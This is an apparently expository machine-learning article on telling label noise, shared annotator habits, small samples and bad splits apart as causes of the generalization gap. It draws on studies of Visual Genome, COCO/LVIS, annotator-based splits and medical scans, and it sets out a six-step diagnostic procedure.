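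*Unified Visual Relationship Detection with Vision and Language Models* (2023) reports overfitting but gives no figures for it. Its training batches mix Visual Genome with two datasets of people interacting with objects, HICO-DET and V-COCO, and 40% of the examples come from Visual Genome. Raising that share further made the model overfit Visual Genome. Small sample size clearly contributed to overfitting on V-COCO, which has fewer than 5,000 training images. The overfitting was serious enough that the researchers stopped training on V-COCO after at most 20,000 steps instead of 140,000. Visual Genome has far more images, so size alone is a weaker explanation there, but its many rare predicates and its noisy labels are both possible causes.

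Comparing Visual Genome with cleaner datasets doesn't isolate the effect of label noise. *Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation* (2026) tests its method on VG150 and on the cleaner PSG and IndoorVG. A higher score on PSG could come from its cleaner labels, but it could also come from differences in images, classes or number of examples.

Scores for region descriptions are low and come from held-out images. *Dense Captioning with Joint Inference and Visual Context* (2016) raised the average precision for locating and describing regions from 5.39 to 9.31 on the first release of Visual Genome, and reached 9.96 on version 1.2. Without the matching training scores, these figures don't show how much the model overfitted. The higher score on version 1.2 may not be due to better labels alone, since a new release can change other things too. Work on grounding,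 in which a model finds the region that a phrase describes, also normally reports only held-out scores.

Object detection offers the most direct evidence that missing labels do harm. Ordinary training treats any region without a labelled box as background, so every object that annotators missed becomes a wrong label. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) instead treats these regions as unlabelled and adjusts the loss to allow for some of them containing objects. On 1,600 object classes from Visual Genome, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 17.35 to 19.89, and under a different weighting of the classes from 9.11 to 10.44. Both versions of the detector learned from the same images and the same rare classes, so the gain probably comes from the handling of missing labels. How much missing labels add to the generalization gap has not been measured, and the test images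 have missing labels too.

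## Errors that the validation set shares with the training set

Researchers usually draw the validation images at random from the labelled collection, so any habit the annotators share appears at about the same rate in the training and validation sets. It changes both scores equally and therefore does not affect the generalization gap.

The example of men riding bikes in the first section showed how errors shared by the training and validation sets can favour the wrong model. Suppose there are 10,000 such photographs, annotators wrote "on" for 60% of them and "riding" for 40%, and a researcher draws 1,000 for validation. A model that always answers "on" scores about 60% on both sets, while a model that always correctly answers "riding" scores about 40%.

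A larger validation set doesn't help. The model that correctly predicts "riding" would beat the model that predicts "on" by luck about 2% of the time with 100 validation images, and almost never with 1,000. Mean recall doesn't help much either, because each model finds all the relationships with one label and none with the other, so both score 50%. Careful labels for even 20 of the photographs would show which model is right, because the "on" model would score 0% and the "riding" model 100%.

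Real models agree on most images, so the effect is usually smaller. If two models differ on 5% of images, and 60% of the labels on those images match the habit while 40% match the truth, the better model scores 1 point lower than the other (5% × (0.6 − 0.4)), which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

### Guessing the predicate from the object names

Zellers and colleagues measured how well a model can score on Visual Genome using label patterns alone. Their frequency baseline counts how often each predicate links each pair of object names in the training images, then uses those counts to choose predicates for new images without using the images themselves. The table gives its scores for predicate classification, where the evaluation supplies the correct boxes and object names.

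| Method | Recall@20 | Recall@50 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 49.4 | 59.9 | 64.1 |
| Frequency baseline, overlapping boxes only | 53.6 | 60.6 | 62.2 |
| Neural Motifs, the full model | 58.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 |

Later papers usually quote 62.2%, the result for the version of the baseline that links two objects only if their boxes overlap. The full model, which does use the image, scores 4.9 points higher. This lead nearly disappears when the models also have to find and name the objects. Recall@100 is then 30.3 for the full model and 30.1 for the baseline, with the same object detector.

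Part of the explanation is that Recall@100 is a lenient test. In the 78% of images with fewer than 100 candidate relationships, ranking them hardly matters, and the score depends mostly on choosing the right predicate for each pair of objects. The most common predicate for a pair of object names matches the recorded one 70% of the time, and the five most common include it 97% of the time.

A high score for the baseline doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. People do wear shirts, and a model should learn that. But the counts also reflect annotators' habits. VG150 has separate classes for "wearing" and "wears", and a photograph can't show which one an annotator would choose. Li and colleagues found that "wearing" is the most common predicate for a woman and a shirt in both the training and test sets, so a model that always prefers it scores better on both. The 62.2% reflects both real patterns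 and annotators' habits, and the usual split can't separate them.

### A split that changes the frequencies

Li and colleagues divided the images differently so that the frequencies learned in training would mislead a model at test time. They called the result VG-OOD, for "out of distribution", and built it in three steps:

1. For each pair of object names, they counted the predicates and sorted them from rarest to commonest.
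2. They put the rarest predicates, up to 20% of the pair's relationships, on a test list. "Woman holding shirt" is one example.
3. They moved an image to the test set if 70% of its relationships were on the list.

Li and colleagues checked the effect with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Averaged over pairs of object names, the divergence between the training and test distributions of predicates was 0.82 on the usual split and 7.55 on VG-OOD.

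They then trained the Neural Motifs model on each split with and without its frequency prior, which adds an amount to each predicate's score based only on the two object names. The combined score is the average of the other four columns.

| Split | Frequency prior | Mean Recall@50 | Mean Recall@100 | Recall@50 | Recall@100 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | No | 15.3 | 16.5 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 40.9 |
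| Usual | Yes | 16.5 | 17.8 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 41.8 |
| VG-OOD | No | 12.5 | 13.0 | 59.8 | 60.5 | 36.5 |
| VG-OOD | Yes | 11.3 | 11.9 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 34.9 |

The prior raises all four scores on the usual split and lowers all four on VG-OOD. Its 0.9-point gain on the usual split therefore depends on the test labels having the same frequencies as the training labels.

The result is weaker evidence of which model uses the image better. VG-OOD fills its test set with labels that are rare for their pair of objects, so guessing from training frequencies is bound to lower a model's score. A model that ignored the image and gave an uncommon label for each pair would also score higher.

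Rare labels also include a disproportionate share of the mistakes. If 5% of an object pair's labels are mistakes, and all of them are among the rarest 20%, which make up the test list, then a quarter of the test labels are mistakes. Some of the other test labels differ from the training labels only in the choice of synonym. For a woman and a shirt, "wearing" is prominent in VG-OOD's training set and "wears" in its test set, so the split penalizes a model for learning "wearing".

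The new test images also have fewer recorded relationships, 4.1 each compared with 6.9 on the usual split, probably because sparsely labelled images pass the 70% rule more easily. An image with one relationship needs only that one on the list, while an image with seven needs five. Score differences between the two splits therefore mix several effects, and only comparisons within a split are informative.

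VG-OOD also misses some shared labeling habits. In the example of the 10,000 bikes, "riding" makes up 40% of the labels, well above the 20% limit, so neither word would go on the test list.

### Two sets of outlines for the same photographs

Careful second labels for the same images give a more direct test. The makers of a later dataset, LVIS, relabelled many of COCO's images. *Sfumato Supervision* (Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin, 2024, revised 2026) compared the two sets of labels on 24,809 images, treating LVIS as the better reference without assuming that every LVIS outline is exact.

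Their audit found these differences:

- COCO omits 24.6% of the objects in LVIS, counting only classes that LVIS checked in the image.
- Where outlines of the same object overlap well, the two datasets give different classes for 3.1%. In 88.9% of those cases the classes belong to the same broad group.
- COCO's outlines are simpler, with a median of 42.4% as many corner points as the LVIS outlines.
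- The areas inside the outlines have a mean IoU of 0.823, but the mean Boundary IoU is only 0.730, and it is below 0.75 for 47.0% of objects.

Boundary IoU compares only a strip along the inside of each outline, 2% of the image's diagonal in width, or 16 pixels for a photograph of 640 by 480. Suppose an annotator draws a square object's outline 3 pixels too far in on every side. The ordinary IoU is 0.88 if the object is 100 pixels wide and 0.94 if it is 200, but the Boundary IoU is 13/19, or 0.68, in both cases. Large objects in COCO have a mean Boundary IoU of 0.632, so their outlines probably differ from the reference by more pixels than those of smaller objects.

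Kimhi and colleagues then trained the same network twice on the same images, once with the original COCO labels and once with reference labels. They scored each version against both the original and the reference validation labels, using average precision (AP) computed on object outlines instead of bounding boxes. They repeated the comparison with two other networks.

| Network | Validation labels | Trained on original labels | Trained on reference labels | Lead of the original-label version |
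|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 29.83 | 28.31 | +1.52 |
| ResNet-50 | Reference | 30.45 | 30.89 | −0.44 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Original | 30.22 | 28.76 | +1.46 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Reference | 30.69 | 31.26 | −0.57 |
| Swin-Tiny | Original | 30.59 | 28.71 | +1.88 |
| Swin-Tiny | Reference | 30.94 | 31.34 | −0.40 |

Kimhi and colleagues call this reversal the "Noisy Validation Illusion". Someone with only COCO's original validation labels would conclude that the more careful training labels had made the model about 1.5 points worse.

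Chance could explain any one of the leads on reference labels. When Kimhi and colleagues repeated the training on original labels from three random starting points, the ResNet-50 scores had a standard deviation of 0.26. The difference between two independent runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so a lead of 0.44 is unremarkable, while a lead of 1.52 is about four standard deviations. The 0.26 is a rough guide because they did not repeat the training on reference labels and scored the repeated runs on only 350 of the 2,000 validation images.

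The reversal is better supported than those small leads suggest. It appears with all three networks, and changing the validation labels shifts the score difference by 1.96 to 2.28 points for each. A lucky training run would probably raise a model's score on both kinds of validation label, so luck in training explains little of that shift.

The reference labels may also give an unfair advantage, because a model trained on LVIS outlines learns the LVIS annotators' habits. The reason to trust the reference ranking is that LVIS's outlines are more careful, and the AP scores can't independently confirm that ranking. However, 52.9% of the training reference consists of original COCO labels, which Kimhi and colleagues kept for classes that LVIS had not checked. A complete set of new labels might have produced a larger difference.

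### When the ranking changes

The ranking of six detectors stayed largely stable in the 2026 re-annotation of COCO by Penquitt and colleagues. This need not contradict the result above, because the six detectors were up to 28 points apart on the original labels, far more than labelling habits could shift them. Two pairs of detectors with adjacent ranks still changed places. RT-DETR-L led YOLOv8-L by 0.7 points on the original labels and trailed by 0.6 on the new ones, and Faster R-CNN went from 2.6 points ahead of YOLO-World to 0.7 behind.

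COCO's original validation labels are adequate for telling a strong detector from a weak one, but they are unreliable for differences of a point or two, especially if one model has learned more of the dataset's labeling patterns than the other. This is always the case when comparing a model trained on cleaned labels with one trained on uncleaned labels.

Kimhi and colleagues also compared the effects of shared and random labeling errors. They altered COCO training outlines artificially and scored the resulting models on reference labels. Shrinking every outline lowered the AP from 30.10 to 20.85, enlarging every outline lowered it to 22.88, and choosing between the two at random for each object lowered it to 28.23. If outlines are shrunk and enlarged equally often, a network does best by predicting something in between, which is close to the true edge. If all the outlines are too small, it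 learns to draw small outlines. That network would have scored higher on validation labels with the same fault, as the models did in the experiment with shifted boxes in the previous section.

### Splitting by annotator

Another way to expose labellers' habits is to split the data by labeller, so that nobody contributes to both the training and test sets. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three English datasets in which crowd workers wrote the examples. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. In MNLI, workers wrote sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither.

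They first added each worker's identifier to the input of BERT, a language model, to see whether knowing the writer helped. They then took five workers who had written few examples, used only those workers' examples for testing, and compared the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They did this for five groups of workers per dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Change on unseen workers, in points |
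|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, so the random split had overstated how well the model would do on questions from new people. The results for the other two datasets were mixed, and the CommonsenseQA figures varied a lot between repeated runs.

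Accuracy could also fall on unseen workers' questions because those questions are harder. To check, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific worker at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that worker's examples into training while keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were just harder, this should have made little difference. But accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model was learning the worker's way of writing. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, and Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and more even division of work made the model less sensitive to individual writers. They recommend using separate annotators for test sets.

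Splitting by annotator detects labeling habits that differ between people. In the bike example, 60% of labels are "on". If 60% of workers always write "on" and the rest always write "riding", a model that always answers "on" will score 100% on some unseen workers and 0% on others. If every worker writes "on" 60% of the time, the model will score about 60% on all of them. The split distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't show that "riding" was the better word in either.

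### Labelling style in medical scans

Labeling software may also cause such differences. Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Generalization*, studied brain scans from six clinical trials of treatments for multiple sclerosis. Within each trial, experts corrected software-drawn outlines of the brain lesions that the disease causes. The experts overlapped between trials, but the trials ran at different times and may have used different versions of the software.

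The researchers trained a separate network on each trial and measured its Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlined regions divided by the sum of their sizes. The network trained on the RRMS-A trial scored 0.784 on that trial's test patients. On another trial, PPMS-B, it scored 0.646, while the network trained on PPMS-B scored 0.742. A random split within either trial would not have revealed this difference.

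A further test suggests that the labels caused the drop, rather than differences in patients or scanners. Nichyporuk and colleagues trained one network on all six trials, with each scan's trial as an extra input, so they could choose any trial's labeling style at test time. On the PPMS-B scans, the network scored 0.744 with the PPMS-B style and 0.667 with the RRMS-A style, although the scans and nearly all of the network's parameters were the same.

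The network's internal settings for each trial fell into groups that matched the version of the labelling process rather than the type of disease. Two trials of the same form of multiple sclerosis, SPMS-A and SPMS-B, were in different groups.

More training data did not solve the problem. A network trained on all six trials, without the source trial as an input, had six times as many patients in its training set but did worse than the single-trial networks on five of the six trials. On RRMS-A, for example, it scored 0.766, while the single-trial network scored 0.784. The pooled network had no information about which style of outline each test label would follow.

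### Why nobody can run the test on Visual Genome

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) used Mechanical Turk identifiers to track the 2,674 workers who wrote Visual Genome's 5.4 million region descriptions. The busiest 20% did 91.8% of the description tasks. Workers tended to stick with an approach once it got their work accepted, and their accuracy hardly changed over months. About 7% gradually came to write generic phrases that would fit almost any image. So a few hundred people whose habits changed little wrote most of the sentences from which other workers extracted the relationships.

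The public Visual Genome files don't include worker identifiers, so outside researchers can't divide the labels by worker. Neither the readme, which lists every field in each file, nor the dataset's Hugging Face page lists a field for workers.

Even with the identifiers, it would be hard to divide the dataset cleanly. Hata and colleagues count 605,443 description tasks, each covering one image, or about six per image. If people reserved for testing did 30% of the work, and six different workers, chosen at random, described each image, only 0.07% of images, or about 80, would have descriptions from reserved workers alone. A more practical design would split the images as usual, delete the reserved workers' labels from the training images, and score each test image only on the labels those workers supplied. Recall suits this design because it counts only recorded relationships. The design would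 also need the identifiers of the workers who turned sentences into relationships, since they chose some of the wording.

The test might show less on Visual Genome than it did on OpenBookQA. OpenBookQA's workers wrote the questions themselves, so the model saw their writing style in its input. Visual Genome's software gave workers randomly selected images, so a photograph doesn't indicate who described it. To a model that sees only the photograph, one worker's preference for "on" is a random label error, which widens the generalization gap. Predicate classification is a possible exception, because the model also receives the object names that workers chose. If the people who write "person" instead of "man" also tend to write "on" instead of "riding", the model can infer that habit from the names.

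## How to find out why the gap is there

Noisy labels, too few images or a bad split can each explain why a 15-point training gain comes with only a 3-point validation gain. The six steps below help to tell these causes apart, starting with the one that takes the least work. Steps 1 to 3 need no extra training. Most of the steps compare two versions of a model, such as an early and a late epoch or a small and a large network, so it helps to keep every saved version.

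### 1. Plot both scores for every epoch

The gap can be measured after each epoch by scoring the model on the validation set and on a fixed random sample of training images, using the same code for both. The training score that most software prints is less reliable because it averages over an epoch in which the model was still changing, often with dropout on and images randomly cropped. It is therefore usually too low, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

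In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) replaced a share of the MNIST training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, then trained a small network on the digits for 200 epochs. The test labels were correct.

| Wrong training labels | Training accuracy, epoch 5 | Training accuracy, epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
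|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.0% | 99.2% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 59.1% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 39.3% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 96.3% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, training accuracy was close to the share of correct labels, because the network had learned the digits but hardly any of the errors. It then climbed again as the network fitted the wrong labels, half of them by about epoch 20. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and then fell. A training curve that levels off and climbs again while the validation curve falls is therefore a sign of random label errors, and the accuracy at which it levels off is a rough estimate of 1 − ε. Human errors probably produce a less distinct plateau, because networks fit errors on ambiguous images sooner.

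Noisy validation labels make a drop in accuracy look smaller. If 20% of the test labels had also been wrong at random, the drop from 97.3% to 85.5% would have looked like a drop from 77.9% to 68.7%.

A network may have fitted wrong labels even if its validation accuracy doesn't fall. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 1,400 of which showed cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks eventually became less accurate on new cats and dogs as they fitted the cars' labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy on new cats and dogs after they had fitted every car's label, and it declined little afterwards. The pattern was much the same when the randomly labelled photographs showed cats and dogs instead of cars.

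### 2. Relabel a small sample of both sets

Several people can relabel a random sample of, say, 400 training images and 400 validation images without seeing the original labels. Diao and Giunchiglia's crowd workers needed 5.5 minutes for 50 photographs, so three new labels for each of the 800 images would take about four and a half hours of work. Relabeling Visual Genome relationships would take much longer, because the annotators would also have to look for relationships that nobody recorded.

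Researchers can sort each sample into images whose original label was correct and images whose original label was wrong, and count how often the model gives the original label in each group. For example, the model might reproduce 80% of the wrong labels in the training sample and 30% of those in the validation sample. It never trained on the validation labels, so it would probably have given about 30% of the wrong training labels anyway, through labeling habits common to both samples or by chance, and the other 50 percentage points are memorization.

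Without the validation sample, researchers can easily mistake a habit of confusing certain classes for memorization. In another of Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments, 40% of the digits had the label of the next digit up, so many 3s had the label "4". After one epoch, the network's answers matched the wrong labels for 21% of the mislabelled digits. But the network also called some correctly labelled 3s "4", and Baygorrea and Gomes calculated that it would have matched 19% of the wrong labels even if its answers had nothing to do with which digits were mislabelled.

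If the two sets are equally noisy, the earlier formula for the generalization gap also shows how much of the gap comes from correctly labelled images and how much from mislabelled ones. If most of it comes from the correctly labelled images, the gap has little to do with label noise.

This step is unreliable if the sample contains too few wrong labels. At a noise rate of 15%, 400 images contain about 60 wrong labels. If the model reproduces 54 of them, the 95% interval for the true share is 80% to 95%, which is precise enough. At a noise rate of 2%, there would be only eight, and the annotators' own mistakes could easily outnumber them. Automatic error detection can't replace the random sample because it tends to miss errors that come from habits annotators share.

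### 3. Score the validation images on both sets of labels

Scoring the early and late versions of the model on the relabelled validation images, against both the original labels and the reference labels, gives four scores. These give two gains to compare, one from the early to the late version under each set of labels.

These gains are often small, so sample size matters more here. The earlier example's margin of error was 0.9 points with 5,000 images, and it would be about 3 points with 400.

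Relabelling only the images on which the two versions give different answers measures the difference in accuracy as precisely as relabelling the whole set, because an image on which they agree adds nothing to the difference, whatever its true label is. If the versions disagree on 600 of 5,000 validation images, relabelling those 600 gives the same difference as relabelling all 5,000. The annotators shouldn't know which version gave which answer. The 600 images can't be used to estimate the noise rate, because models tend to disagree on hard images. The method doesn't work for AP or Recall@K, where the output for almost every image changes a little.

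Wrong validation labels can shrink or even reverse a real difference between models. For this reason, *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) tests clinical models on validation data with deliberately perturbed measurements but unchanged labels.

As in the comparison of COCO with LVIS, a model that trained on labels from the reference annotators may have an unfair advantage.

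### 4. Vary the size of the training set

One test is to train the same network on a random quarter and a random half of the training images, leaving the labels as they are. If each run makes the same number of passes through its own images, the two extra runs together take three quarters as much compute as a full run. If a plot of the validation score on reference labels against the number of images is still rising steeply between the half and the full set, more images would probably help. If it has levelled off, more images with labels from the same annotators probably won't.

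The curve rises whether the gap comes from random label errors or from too few images, because adding images reduces the harm from both. Only the groups from step 2 separate these two causes. When annotators share labeling habits, the extra images repeat the same errors, so the curve on reference labels stays flat.

A run on fewer images also makes fewer updates, which can spoil the comparison because the model may have had less opportunity to memorize. It helps to check that all the runs reach a similar training score. Small subsets can also spoil the comparison by leaving few examples of rare classes. A quarter of VG150 would still contain about 1,600 "riding" relationships, but a predicate with 40 examples in the full dataset would have only about ten.

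### 5. Add known label errors

Perturbed model validation tests whether a model can fit wrong labels. As *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (2022) describes it, the tester alters an increasing share of the training labels, retrains the model each time, and scores it on the altered labels. A variant scores the same retrained models on the original training labels.

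Suppose a ten-class model matches 90% of its original training labels, and the tester changes 20% of the labels at random and retrains it. If the model learns only shared patterns, it will match about 72% of the altered labels and still match 90% of the original ones. If it memorizes everything, it will match 100% of the altered labels and 80% of the original ones. A steep drop in the training score as the errors increase is reassuring, because a score that stays high means the model can fit labels that have no basis in the images.

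This step takes the most compute of the first five, since each noise level needs a full training run. The result depends strongly on when training stops. With 20% of the labels altered, the MNIST network's training accuracy was 79.0% at epoch 5 and 99.2% at epoch 200, so the network would pass the test at epoch 5 and fail it at epoch 200. The runs with altered labels should stop at the same point as the run under investigation.

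Zhang and colleagues found that large networks eventually fit random labels at any noise rate, so a high score after long training doesn't show that the model memorized real errors. Random changes are also harder to fit than human mistakes. For VG150, changing some "riding" labels to "on" would be a more realistic test than changing them to random predicates.

A team can avoid most of the work by altering 1% of the labels in one ordinary training run and keeping a list of them. On VG150's training set, that would be about 750 images. Counting how many of the altered labels the network reproduces after each epoch shows when memorization begins. Altering only 1% of the labels should do little harm to the final model.

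### 6. Measure memorization inside the network

Two methods from 2026 look for memorization in the network's internal features or gradients, without relabelling. Both are research tools and don't replace step 2.

The first is the random-label prediction head, which Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image a fixed random label in addition to its real one, and trained an extra output layer to predict the random label from the network's final features. Its errors changed only that layer, so it did not affect the rest of the network's training. The random labels have nothing to do with what the images show, so the layer can predict them only if the features identify individual images.

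One experiment gave ImageNet images random labels from a set of 100,000, so a guess would be right 0.001% of the time. By the end of training, an extra layer on a vision transformer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels. Its accuracy started to rise slightly before epoch 20, when the training and test scores began to separate.

A low score early in training could mean only that the extra layer is new. To check, Becker and colleagues froze the network as it stood after each epoch and trained a fresh layer on it. The early scores were still low, which confirms that the faster method's scores reflect the state of the network and not that of the layer. The check takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate training run for every epoch. The faster method also adds compute, since with 768 features and 100,000 random labels, the extra layer has about 77 million weights, nearly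 as many as the network itself.

A high score shows that the network has memorized images, but not that memorizing them does harm. Becker and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on features that helped the extra layer. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images, it lowered test accuracy. It did not help on small subsets of ImageNet either, although memorization was stronger there. The penalty improved test accuracy substantially after they added wrong labels to ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the network trained with the penalty could no longer recognise those classes.

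Penalizing memorization can help diagnose the gap. If the penalty raises the score on reference labels, the network was probably memorizing errors or details it didn't need. If it lowers the score, the dataset probably has too few images of some kinds, and memorization was helping. A low memorization score at the final layer isn't conclusive, because penalizing that layer alone moved some of the memorization into layers 2 to 6 of the 12.

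The second method uses gradients, which determine how each training image changes the weights of the network's last layer. Early in training, most of the gradients lie along a few shared directions. When the network starts to fit wrong labels one by one, the gradients spread over many more directions, and once it has fitted those labels the spread shrinks again. Bathula and Joshi (2026) call this pattern *Fisher Rank Inflation*, after the Fisher information matrix, a related summary of gradients.

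They measure the spread with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the variation that lies along direction k. The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 4 if it is spread evenly over four. Shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 2.8.

Bathula and Joshi trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. The highest effective rank during training was about 29 with correct labels, 63 with 20% wrong labels, 79 with 40% and 97 with 60%. They then removed images one at a time to see which raised the rank most. With the "worst" human labels from CIFAR-10N, 39.7% of the images they examined had wrong labels, compared with 94.4% of the 100 images that raised the rank most.

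Hard images with correct labels don't seem to produce the effect. In a separate test with half the labels altered, Bathula and Joshi compared images whose wrong labels had been memorized with the correctly labelled images that had the highest losses. The memorized images raised the effective rank, while the hard ones lowered it slightly on average.

The method is limited as a diagnostic. Beyond the top 100, the ranking poorly separates wrong labels from correct ones. On CIFAR-10N, a randomly chosen wrong label ranked above a randomly chosen correct one only 61% of the time. With a vision transformer and half the labels altered, only 69% of the top 100 were wrong. On CIFAR-10N, the rise in rank began on average 29 epochs before test accuracy fell, but Bathula and Joshi defined its start using the highest value of the whole run, which is known only after training ends. A peak of 63 also means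 little without a comparison run on the same network with cleaner labels.

### Combining the results

Steps 1 to 3 measure three changes between the early and late versions. In the table, "flat" means a change smaller than the sampling margin.

| Training score | Validation, original labels | Validation, reference labels | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Memorized label errors | Confirm with step 2, since memorized correct labels give the same pattern |
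| Up | Up | Flat | Shared labelling habits | Don't count the gain, and choose models on reference labels |
| Up | Up | Up | A real gain | Keep the late version |
| Up | Flat or down | Up | A real gain that errors in the validation labels hide | Keep the late version and relabel more of the validation set |
| Up | Down | Down | Memorization that harms answers on new images | Stop earlier, constrain the model or correct the training labels |

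In this invented example, a team trains a model to choose the predicate for a pair of objects in VG150. Between an early and a late epoch, training accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and validation accuracy from 58% to 61%. The team relabels 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs and finds 200 wrong labels in each sample. The table shows how many of the original labels the model reproduces at each epoch.

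| Sample (invented figures) | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 800 correct labels | 550 | 590 |
| Training, 200 wrong labels | 50 | 160 |
| Validation, 800 correct labels | 530 | 545 |
| Validation, 200 wrong labels | 50 | 65 |

On the 200 validation pairs with wrong labels, the early version gives the reference label 90 times and the late version 80 times. Accuracy on reference labels is (530 + 90)/1,000, or 62.0%, for the early version and (545 + 80)/1,000, or 62.5%, for the late one. If exactly one version is right on 10% of the pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, so the half-point gain counts as flat. The training score is up, validation on original labels is up by 3 points, and validation on reference labels is flat. This pattern matches the second row of the decision table.

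Half of the 3-point validation gain comes from wrong labels that the late version never trained on, so it has learned some of the annotators' habits. These habits don't explain most of the 15-point training gain, 11 points of which come from wrong training labels. In the late version, wrong labels account for 9.5 points of the 14-point gap and correct ones for 4.5. The model learned a lot about its training labels in the extra epochs but almost nothing about relationships, so the team would do as well with the early version.

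### Other causes that look like label noise

Rare classes can produce a large gap even if every label is right. One way to check is to compute the gap for each class separately. If the gap is concentrated in classes with few training examples, scarcity is the more likely cause, and the remedy is more examples of those classes.

Tools that look for high losses can mistake correctly labelled examples of rare classes for wrongly labelled ones. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other to train on. They used photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, with 20% of the training labels altered. Early in training, the method discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes because those examples had higher losses than most of the wrongly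 labelled ones, and its accuracy on both classes was zero.

Ordinary overfitting to a small sample affects common classes as well. It appears in step 2 as a gap among correctly labelled images and in step 4 as a score that keeps rising with more images.

Duplicates across the split, by contrast, make the gap look too small. People often upload several photographs of the same scene, and if one lands in the training set and another in the validation set, the model can get the second one right by repeating a memorized label. Searching for near-identical images with features from any pretrained network takes little computing time. The duplicates are worth examining before deletion, because any differences in how two annotators described nearly the same photograph are direct examples of inconsistent labeling.

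The two sets may also come from different sources. MNIST's test digits, for example, come from different writers than its training digits, so part of any gap there reflects unfamiliar handwriting. One test is to train a classifier to tell training images from validation images. If it does clearly better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the sets differ. Another test is to pool the images, split them again at random and retrain. If the gap shrinks, the original split caused at least part of it. Neither test detects a difference in labelling rules if the images themselves are alike, but the noise rates from step 2 may.

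### When to stop training if the validation labels are noisy

Early stopping keeps the model from the epoch with the best validation score. Without clean validation labels, that score is noisy. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* notes that a noisy validation set is usually the only kind available, because a clean one requires manual labelling.

Some theory supports using a noisy validation set anyway. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a classifier with nearly the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels is close to the best classifier, and that even a small noisy validation set estimates that accuracy well. However, shared labelling habits can still give the wrong epoch the highest noisy score.

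Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid validation labels altogether. Their method, Label Wave, counts how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next. As the network learns shared patterns, its predictions settle and the count falls. When it starts to fit wrong labels, it also becomes less consistent on correctly labelled images, and the count rises. The method stops at the first low point:

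1. After each epoch, record the predicted class of every training image.
2. Count the images whose prediction differs from the previous epoch.
3. Average the count over the last k epochs to smooth out chance variation.
4. If the average is the lowest so far, save the model.
5. If the average has failed to reach a new low p times in a row, stop and return the saved model.

Suppose the counts for seven epochs are 9,000, 6,000, 4,400, 4,000, 4,600, 5,200 and 5,600. With k = 2, the averages from the second epoch onwards are 7,500, 5,200, 4,200, 4,300, 4,900 and 5,400. The lowest average is at epoch 4, so with p = 3, training stops after epoch 7 and the method returns the model from epoch 4.

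Yuan and colleagues compared Label Wave with ordinary early stopping, which holds out part of the noisy training set for validation. The table gives accuracy on correct test labels after training with 40% of the labels altered at random.

| How the epoch was chosen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the training set held out | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| 10% held out | 79.9% | 48.4% |
| 20% held out | 78.9% | 46.0% |
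| 30% held out | 77.4% | 43.7% |
| Label Wave, nothing held out | 81.6% | 51.0% |
| Best epoch in hindsight | 81.8% | 51.1% |

Much of Label Wave's advantage over using a validation set comes from training on more images. With only 80% of CIFAR-10 for training, Label Wave reached about 79.5% accuracy, 0.6 points better than validation on the other 20%. The remaining 2 points of its advantage came from training on that 20% as well. On human labeling errors, its accuracy was within half a point of the best epoch's on both CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

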